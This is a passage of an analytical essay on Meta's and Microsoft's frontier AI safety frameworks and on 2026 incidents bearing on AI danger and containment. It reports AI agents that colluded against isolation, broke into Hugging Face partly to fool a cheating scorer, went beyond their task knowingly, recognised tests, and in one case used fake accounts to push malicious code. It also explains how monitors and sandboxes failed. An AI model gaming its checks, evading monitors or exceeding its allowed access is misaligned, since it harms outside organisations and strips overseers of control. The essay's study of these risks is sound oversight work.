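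Zuckerberg and Wang differ over what would keep people safe. Zuckerberg thinks people could live safely beside an AI that directs its own goals, provided that the balance of power favours them. Wang's doubt about an AI 1,000 times smarter than people applies regardless of who else has AI or how the system came to exist. If "1,000 times smarter" means 1,000 times as efficient as everyone else's AI, the rest would outweigh that system only if it ran on less than about 0.1% of the world's computing power, so giving people a majority of computing power would not be enough.

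Zuckerberg and Wang also differ over how much choice labs have. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that a lab that does not put a lot of computing power into self-improvement will fall behind once it becomes possible. That is close to the fatalism Wang complains about, although Wang did not apply the complaint to his employer. Wang may disagree with Zuckerberg less than his tone implies, because he warned only about "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, which few people in the industry openly defend. He did not say which constraints would be enough.

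In Meta's defence, Wang wrote that the company was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" for each step. He also cited Meta's months-long delay of Muse. The delay shows that Meta will give up some time for safety in a product whose faults customers might notice. It is much weaker evidence of how Meta would treat a model used only internally for AI research.

Wang's other example, Zuckerberg's call to limit the computing power that labs use for self-improvement, is more relevant to Wang's own warning. But Zuckerberg asked for "the significant majority" of computing power to serve people, Wang described this as "the vast majority", and neither gave a figure. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital investments in 2026, largely for AI. If four-fifths of what that money buys served customers, Meta would still have at least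 $27 billion worth left for self-improving AI.

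## What the companies' safety frameworks count as catastrophic

Meta and Microsoft have each published two main versions of a safety framework, in which they take seriously several dangers that their leaders have dismissed in public. Under Meta's framework, Alexandr Wang approves the company's strongest models for release. He warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of AI.

Meta's safety framework defines a catastrophic outcome as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity. Microsoft's framework covers threats to national security and to public safety on a large scale, and neither framework discusses extinction.

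### Meta's list of catastrophes

In its Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) named six outcomes that it had to try to prevent. Three involved computers: an AI breaking into a well-defended corporate network by itself, an AI finding and exploiting unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can repair them, and fraud that causes widespread economic damage. The other three were a model helping people with little skill to make known biological or chemical weapons, helping experts to make the most harmful known biological agents, and helping experts to invent new ones. The list did not include loss of control, a danger that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called absurd.

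Meta put an outcome on the list only if it met four conditions. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of that path. The harm had to be devastating, it had to be something people could not already cause with existing tools, and it had to be either immediate or irreversible. The last condition excludes harm that builds up slowly, which Meta says it handles elsewhere.

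Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (7 April 2026), keeps the six outcomes in revised form and adds two under loss of control. An attack on a company with typical security can now count, whereas in 2025 the victim had to follow best practice. The cyber outcomes also now require "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Significant financial loss is a low bar for a catastrophe, since ordinary ransomware gangs already cause heavy losses. However, Meta counts only attacks that AI makes much cheaper or faster.

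### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In 2025 a model reached Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This test becomes harder to meet as more companies build good models. If a terrorist group could make a weapon with either Meta's model or a rival's equally good one, neither model would be critical, because the group could use the other. This would be true even if the group could not make the weapon without AI.

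In version 2 Meta mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which it defines as being a material factor. It also now compares what a model makes possible with what people could do without general-purpose AI. In 2025 it compared this with what they could do using existing tools, which might include other companies' AI. People often defend releasing model weights by saying that something more dangerous can already be downloaded. Under version 2, the existence of more dangerous downloads should no longer lower a model's rating.

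| Level | 2025: condition and action | 2026: condition and action |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. Develop with mitigations. |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
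| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift. Release. | Could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

Meta's framework no longer uses the word "stop" for the critical level, but its earlier promise to stop was conditional. Under the 2025 version, Meta would first pause and look for any other obstacle between the model and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and retest the model, which could then drop to the high level and continue. The ban on releasing high-risk models applied only until Meta reduced their risk to moderate, which it planned to do.

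Version 2 of Meta's framework still includes a conditional halt. Meta writes that it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also says that the security such a model needs would be incompatible with active development, because too many people would have to work with the model. But Meta's summary of the risk levels requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable", which leaves more room to continue development.

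Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version of the company's safety framework "more rigorous". The testing is more rigorous, and so are the conditions, since more models will now count as high-risk. But the consequences of reaching the critical level are less strict, because Meta replaced an instruction to stop with an instruction to proceed carefully.

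### Numbers for hacking and biology

Meta's 2025 framework had no numerical thresholds because the company thought the science was too immature. Version 2 has several, but Meta presents most of them as examples that it may change.

For hacking, Meta begins with simple puzzles in which a model must break into a single target and find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Ten tries make this a sensitive alarm. If a model has a 13% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the puzzle at least once is

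1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as high-risk until it has taken harder tests. It keeps that rating if, for example, it gets through a defended corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or writes a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

Meta gives an example of the safeguards a high-risk model must have in biology. On BioTIER, a set of questions that could help someone develop a biological weapon, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum drops to 40% when testers use known tricks for getting around refusals, so a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions in that test. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried twice would get an unsafe answer from such a model 84% of the time. Meta says it may demand more of dangerous models, and it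 looks for users who keep trying. Its first result was 98% safe responses to ordinary questions, far above the minimum.

Once Meta has released a model's weights, it cannot watch for persistent users. For those releases, it promises to consider attackers who retrain the model, and to train the model on dangerous subjects to find out how capable it could become. This is the right test, and it is much harder to pass. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, is based on the successor to a model for which Meta could not rule out high risk in either biology or hacking before adding safeguards. The safety of Muse Spark Open therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can remove its extra safety training.

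### Meta's tests for loss of control

Meta doesn't try to list the disasters an uncontrolled AI might cause. It asks whether people could still evaluate a model before deploying it and monitor it afterwards, because it found that many routes to disaster pass through a failure of one or the other. It describes four ways this might happen:

- AI speeds up AI research until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test them.
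- A model's behaviour in tests no longer predicts its behaviour in use.
- A model disables or corrupts the systems that monitor it.
- A model evades those systems by adapting its behaviour to what they look for.

This approach has a practical advantage because engineers can check whether their monitors work, while nobody can list everything a superintelligence might do. Meta says in a footnote that it assumes "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" if people permanently lost control, because no system will always perform as intended.

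Meta tests models in two stages. It first checks whether a model can reliably finish software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately change its score on a test, or pursue a conflicting side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. A model that can do any of these goes on to harder tests, which check whether it can do the research of a senior engineer who improves AI at Meta, and whether it can recognise a test or a monitor, adapt to it and avoid detection. If Meta cannot rule out that last ability with reasonable confidence, it treats the model as having it.

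Meta gives no score at which loss of control becomes critical. If a model does well enough in the harder tests to contribute substantially to one of the four scenarios, Meta would study it further to decide whether to rate the risk high or critical.

Meta sets no threshold for two important dangers. It lists them as "emerging", meaning it doesn't yet know how to test for them well enough. One is a model escaping containment by copying its own weights to another computer, or by acquiring money and computing power. The other is a gradual loss of oversight, in which people rely on AI for so long that they can no longer understand or overrule its decisions. Meta is honest that its tests are immature, but it still has no threshold for what most people mean by an AI escaping.

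### Who can approve a Meta model

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Under Version 2, the chief AI officer, Wang, and the director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, decide a model's risk level before safeguards. One passage allows either of them to approve deployment after safeguards, but another requires Wang's approval. Wang also runs the lab that builds the models and supervises Yue.

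Under version 2, the board has general oversight of Meta's products and regulatory compliance, while Wang and Yue confirm any changes to the framework. In August, Mark Zuckerberg promised the board a larger role, saying the independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. If their approval covers the framework's thresholds, Meta's managers could no longer loosen the thresholds by themselves.

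This is an improvement, because the directors don't build models and have less reason to want a particular one released. But they would depend on Wang's staff for the evidence, and Zuckerberg controls enough of the shareholders' votes to replace them. The role described for them also covers only releases. Meta writes that loss of control may be about as likely with a model it uses internally as with any other, so the directors could miss a dangerous model that Meta kept for its own research.

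### What Meta found in its own models

Meta promised in version 2 to publish a preparedness report on each frontier release. The first three gave these ratings before safeguards:

| Model | Report date | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April 2026 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June 2026 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
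| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |

After safeguards, Meta rated all three moderate or lower in every area.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a model that did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model's "high" rating means that Meta could not rule out that it would help someone make a weapon, which is a weaker finding than showing that it could. Meta responded by making the model refuse dangerous questions and by monitoring users over long periods.

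The hacking result was more reassuring. Muse Spark solved 65% of the puzzles in Cybench, a standard test, on the first try, but none of the realistic scenarios in another test. Three months later, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the new version solved 93% of the Cybench puzzles, and Meta could no longer rule out the high level, although the model still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at the realistic scenarios.

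Meta did not repeat its tests of hacking by agents for its June report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Muse Spark Contemplating uses several agents to think for longer about hard problems, but people could use it only through a chat window, without tools of their own. Meta reasoned that this limited what anyone could do with it, which is fair as long as access stays the same.

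Loss of control is the hardest area to judge from these reports. Apollo Research, an independent lab that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta's own staff found that the model's output expressed suspicion of being tested in 20% of samples from public benchmarks and 2% from internal ones. They found evidence that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which tested for dangerous abilities. They also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. Meta had written in its 8 April announcement that its evaluations "confirm" the model lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks, which is a stronger claim than the report supports.

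Muse Spark acted harmfully 47.7% of the time in Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether models do harm when working as agents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 51.4% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta gives anything up to 50% as an example of an acceptable score. It published that limit on the day it launched Muse Spark, so it may already have known roughly how the model would score. In Meta's defence, the limit is meant for models that have passed its first stage of tests, and Muse Spark was then mostly a chatbot with little power to act. Still, a limit that allows an agent to act harmfully half the time is hard to defend.

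By July the score had fallen to 1.1%. Muse Spark 1.1 also scored 55% on a test of how well it understands its own situation, up from 29%, so it might have behaved well because it recognised the test. But if its underlying tendency had not changed, it would have had to recognise the test and behave well in about 98% of the cases that would otherwise have gone wrong (1 − 1.1/47.7). Better training more likely explains most of the improvement, though this test alone can't show how well the training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

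AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* lists an incident a month later, on 5 August, during a test Meta was running with Irregular, a security company. A Meta model reportedly got internet access because someone had set up the test environment wrongly, and it exploited a security flaw in another organisation's real service. Meta's July rating did not cover the model's ability to escape containment, so the incident does not contradict that rating. But it suggests that Meta needs a threshold for this ability soon.

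### One model's path through Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's first *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, tracked three dangerous capabilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and working autonomously at an expert level, including on AI research. The current version, published in February 2026, adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, which means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

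A new Microsoft model would go through these steps:

1. Microsoft looks for leading indicators, or early signs of danger, by testing the model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this during and after the main training, after any further training and before deployment, then at least every six months.
2. If the model performs at the frontier, Microsoft assesses it more deeply. Testers try to bring out everything it can do, for instance by training it further or giving it tools and other agents to work with.
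3. Microsoft rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability.
4. If any rating is high or critical, Microsoft tightens security and adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse or release it to trusted users first.
5. Microsoft tests the model again. Every rating must now be low or medium, and executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy it.
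6. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it pauses development and deployment until it has better safeguards.

The last step is clearer than anything in Meta's version 2, and Microsoft has kept it word for word since 2025. How much it is worth depends on the thresholds that lead to it:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Meaningfully helps an expert make a new threat, or a moderately skilled person make a known one | Meaningfully helps an expert make a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
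| Cyberattacks | Meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks | Meaningfully helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts attack hardened targets in new ways |
| Autonomy | Does several days' general work alone, or most coding at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |
| Loss of control | None set | None set |
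| Harmful manipulation | None set | None set |

Microsoft has no critical threshold for loss of control. It defines the danger and says it is researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. It could still pause under the general rule in step 6, but no specified test result would require it to.

The critical level for autonomy in Microsoft's framework comes closest to describing a catastrophic risk. A model that could do all of the company's AI research could speed up the development of later models and leave people less time to check each one. Some models may already be near the high level, if Suleyman was right in 2026 that they can write flawless code.

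Microsoft's process also works least well for autonomy. A model that knows about pathogens can get a lower weapons rating if it refuses to share that knowledge. No similar safeguard can make an agent safe while leaving it able to work alone for days. Medium autonomy means tasks of a few hours, with people stepping in when something complicated goes wrong. Read literally, the framework bars Microsoft from deploying a model of its own that does more, although customers want agents that do. The company will probably have to rewrite this threshold or interpret it generously.

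Microsoft also judges a model by how much it adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. This is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But every open release, including Meta's, can then raise the level of danger Microsoft will accept. Meta avoids this problem by comparing against a world without general-purpose AI.

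The 2026 revision made some checks less frequent. Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment only after a material change to a model's risk, rather than at least every six months, and discusses improving the framework yearly instead of every six months. It also removed a line about automatically monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Such monitoring could have helped catch a model planning to evade control. Products that run on other companies' models seem to fall outside the framework unless Microsoft has retrained those models using more than a third as much computing power as their original training. Microsoft's broader AI rules still apply to these products.

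### Where the frameworks contradict the executives

In 2024 Zuckerberg called most truly catastrophic scenarios science fiction. Less than two years later, Meta was testing whether its models could evade their monitors. LeCun had dismissed the danger of losing control of AI while he was at Meta, which added that risk to its framework about three months after he left. The 2025 version of the framework was compatible with his views on runaway AI, but it fit badly with his claim that language models are too limited to threaten humanity, since Meta was already preparing for models that might help make biological weapons.

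Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay conflicts more directly with version 2 of Meta's framework. He wrote that an AI that directs its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as the balance of power favours people. The framework defines loss of control partly as people permanently losing the ability to direct powerful AI systems, and assumes that this would eventually end in catastrophe. It makes no exception for a favourable balance of power. Zuckerberg might answer that people could let an AI choose its goals and still be able to shut it down, which would satisfy both documents. However, he doesn't state that condition in the essay.

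On biology, Zuckerberg suggested changing strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Meta didn't wait for such examples before rating Muse Spark high-risk based on tests and adding safeguards ahead of the full release. This is a better policy than the one in the essay.

Zuckerberg argued on 15 September that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act on safety, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). Voluntary frameworks are a good example of this, and Meta's has led it to find and reduce real risks. The weakness is that a company can drop its commitments without anyone else's agreement, as Meta did with its promise to stop, 14 months after making it.

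The clearest conflict at Microsoft is between its safety framework and Suleyman's December 2025 promise to abandon any system with the potential to run away. Two months later, Microsoft listed loss of control as a danger it tracks but set no level at which it would act, so its rules require less than Suleyman promised. He has also argued that containment must come before alignment. Microsoft plans strict isolation for critical models, with hardened workstations and limited connections between the model's weights and the outside world, but its stated aim is to stop outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing the weights. Some of the same barriers would help contain a model that was trying to escape, but Microsoft does not say it would test them for that.

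Satya Nadella said in September 2026 that labs should stop and fix agents that hack into systems, which fits the rule about pausing in Microsoft's framework. He also supported independent evaluators working inside AI companies, but the framework falls short of that. Microsoft's own experts, who must be independent of the team that built the model, decide whether outsiders take part in testing, and outsiders sometimes only review tests that Microsoft has already done. Brad Smith went further in 2023 and wanted a government licence for the most powerful models, whereas the framework leaves final approval to Microsoft's executives.

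### Promises, laws and concern

Meta and Microsoft, whose leaders play down catastrophic risk, published these frameworks partly because they had promised to. Sixteen AI companies, including Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

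These commitments explain the first versions of the frameworks well, but the second versions less well. Both first versions appeared in February 2025, and Meta's original instruction to stop development closely matches what it had promised in Seoul. Microsoft still traces its framework to Seoul, but in version 2 Meta dropped both the reference to the commitments and the word "stop".

By 2026 the law had become a stronger influence. Microsoft says in its list of changes that it revised the framework after the European Union finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI and after California and New York passed laws on frontier models. The European code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's framework already covered the first two, and the revision added the others.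 Microsoft also now applies the framework to whichever models these laws cover. The legal changes would explain why the framework includes loss of control without a threshold, because they gave Microsoft a reason to add the subject before it had worked out what to do about it.

Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025, and it has not added harmful manipulation to its framework. Its changes look more like a response to California's law, which took effect in January 2026. That law defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold that Meta now uses, 10²⁶ operations. It addresses the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Meta's new wording, which treats a model as dangerous if it is a material factor in a catastrophe, is much closer to this than "uniquely enable" was. The law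 also requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally and to protect employees who raise concerns, and Meta added provisions on both.

These laws still leave the companies a lot of freedom. California requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the developer choose most of the thresholds, so the parts that nobody required are the best evidence of what a company believes. Meta designed detailed tests for evading monitors, treats a model as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out, and published an embarrassing score of 47.7%. Much of this probably reflects real concern among the people doing the work. Yue, who oversees it, signed the July 2026 statement warning that AI might advance beyond human control, and Wang gave his own warning four months later.

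Microsoft's framework contains less evidence of that kind. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are serious, and so is its promise to pause, but it contains little on loss of control beyond a definition. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft's summary of its yearly report on AI governance, describes controls on what agents may do and joint research with government safety institutes in several countries, but mentions neither the framework nor loss of control. Suleyman's staff were more specific in the draft code of conduct they published in September, which forbids Microsoft's models from resisting shutdown. The framework is due for review by February 2027, which would be a natural time for Microsoft to say what happens to a model that breaks that rule.

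## Evidence on whether language models are dangerous and can be contained

Meta and Microsoft wrote their current safety frameworks before the most revealing evidence about AI risk appeared. Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and AI agents being tested attacked real organisations. Yann LeCun's claim that language models are too limited to be dangerous now looks wrong about hacking. Mustafa Suleyman's view that people should contain AI first and align it afterwards holds up better, because ordinary precautions would have prevented several of the attacks. However, containment turned out to require more than security barriers.

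### What the models can do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a standard estimate. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

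A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved exactly the statement experts had already agreed on. Several independently written checking programs then accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

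When Anthropic simply asked a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it failed, but it made a large advance on a related problem by raising the share of relevant points proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof took months of expert guidance, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

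Six months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that for any δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. The model showed that this is false for some δ. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first fairly famous problem that a language model had resolved.

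The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with LeCun's error formula. If each of the 17 million lines had the same independent chance of being wrong and Claude could never repair a mistake, the error rate would have to be about one in 25 million lines for even a 50% chance of a correct proof. Claude is surely much less reliable than that. It could succeed because Lean rejects a faulty step, and whoever wrote it can then try again.

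Hackers get a similar signal because a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone trying to make a pathogen has to wait for laboratory results and may misread them. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Williams also suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

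Agents can also work for longer. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Meta's framework calls for closer testing for loss of control once a model can reliably do two hours' work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one of them began looking for ways to cheat.

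METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated what followed with help from a researcher at the safety lab Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

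Hundreds of agents broke into a company largely to get around a check for cheating that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

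According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also got into another outside service and some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 5% of it.

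LeCun's comment that the agents were doing what people had asked is only partly right. OpenAI had asked them to hack practice targets, but METR found that some agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and joined it anyway. METR (2025) had already found that models sometimes cheated in its tests while aware that users did not want them to.

METR's account covers only 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from it, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed beyond what the report notes. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

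### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident in the same month. It gave several models a hacking challenge with some safety filters turned off and internet access deliberately left on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that an agent acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

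UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July (Willison 2026, quoting the technical report).

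Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and the other models misbehaved in one of their 79 (about 1%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Every model had an open route to the internet, so the difference probably lies in the models themselves. In the formula for Suleyman's argument, the chance of escape is m × c, where m is the chance that a model would try to do something it shouldn't. The institute had set c close to 1, so the outcome depended almost entirely on m.

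In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

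Newer Claude models did better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason was improved training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### What LeCun can still say

LeCun's best defence is that these systems are no longer the plain text predictors he criticised. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks, and give them software tools and programs that search through many attempts. LeCun could argue that the planning and self-correction come from these additions, and that he always said text prediction lacked both abilities.

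LeCun would have a point, because Lean did a lot to keep Claude's argument on track. But if he defends his view of text prediction this way, he loses the reassurance he drew from it. Companies already build and sell language models with additions like this, so the danger could come before the new kind of machine that he expected to take many years.

Researchers could measure how much reinforcement learning and tools contribute by testing one model before and after reinforcement learning, each time with and without tools. All four versions would attempt the same attack on a sealed network. If only the versions with at least one of these additions made progress, LeCun would have been right about what text prediction can do by itself.

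LeCun may also still be right that AI trails people at physical work and at learning from little data. The results in mathematics don't test either ability. Torres cites a number theorist who thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is a great deal of material to learn from. A machine that learned to drive in about 20 hours, without first training on huge amounts of driving video, would be much better evidence against him.

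Neither weakness would stop an agent from breaking into a company's computer systems. Both matter more for biological weapons, where somebody has to do the laboratory work. A trial could give one group of novices the best available model with its safeguards off and another group only a web search, then compare how far each got with a harmless procedure that needs the same laboratory skills. If the model made little difference, LeCun's claim would hold for one of the worst dangers.

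A trial's result would hold only for the models tested, and people have been poor at predicting what later models can do. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve any further Millennium Prize problem (one of seven problems, each with a $1 million reward) by the end of 2026.

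### OpenAI's missed warnings and new rules

The Hugging Face attack followed two months of warnings, which OpenAI set out in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal research network | An alarm went off, and staff on call advised that they need not stop the test |
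| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service that they had taken over | Shut the service down and closed the known gaps |
| 7 July | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Began getting out through a different flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about it |
| 19–20 July | Had been active inside OpenAI's own systems | Detected them, began containment and told Hugging Face |

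Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Some work stayed paused longer, until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

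OpenAI also changed its response to alarms. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must halt the training run or test (Fortune (2026)). In June, the staff on call understood that agents were misusing an internal service but let them continue. The new rule would have required staff to stop the agents, because the alarm was real. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

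OpenAI's technical report describes a wider plan. The company is tightening access to its research networks, confining agents behind several layers of protection and regularly running automated tests for security holes. It is also monitoring more of the reasoning that models write out, doing more alignment work in training and testing, and centralising its response to incidents. According to the report, the guardrails on OpenAI's released products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but OpenAI had left them off so that the tests would show what the models could do.

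The rule about alarms gives staff a deadline, which makes it far more specific than Suleyman's promise to stop developing any system that could run away. But it helps only if a monitor raises the alarm in time. OpenAI did not detect signs of the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

### Whether containment can come first

Suleyman can argue that nobody had seriously tried containment before these incidents. The British institute deliberately left the internet on. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. All four came from tests by one outside partner, which had left the internet connected by mistake, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Running the tests on a disconnected computer would have prevented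 all four. The British institute now says, much as Suleyman does, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

OpenAI's report contains another argument for Suleyman's order of work. The research prototype was being trained during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and leave one another messages. It may have learned then that getting around restrictions is useful. If so, poor containment made the model's goals worse, and better alignment work afterwards would have had to undo the damage.

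OpenAI thought it had contained its agents. It closed one set of gaps on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents were getting out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. LeCun called the sandboxes leaky and horribly designed. That is a fair criticism of a system that let supposedly isolated agents notice one another. Blaming OpenAI for a flaw that the software's own makers had missed is less fair, and more capable models will find more flaws of this kind.

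Containment also relies increasingly on AI. People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine suspicious activity, and METR needed AI agents to study the attack. If the monitors share the faults of the models they watch, or tend to excuse them, containment is weaker than it looks. Suleyman's plan therefore needs at least some well-aligned models from the start.

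A convincing test of his claim would be to put the strongest available model in a sealed environment and order it to escape while independent experts watch. If the model fails in 1,000 independent attempts, one can be about 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below 0.3%. But a company that ran 20,000 agents, each with a 0.3% chance of escaping, should expect 60 escapes. To keep the chance of even one escape below 1%, each agent's chance would have to be under one in two million, and showing that with the same confidence would take about six million failed attempts.

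Real escape attempts are not independent either. In July one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others. A better test would let the agents cooperate, and testers would have to repeat it with each more capable model. If agents kept failing to escape under those conditions, that would strongly support putting containment first. If each new model escaped from an environment that had held the last one, developers would have to solve alignment before going further.

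### From hacking to extinction

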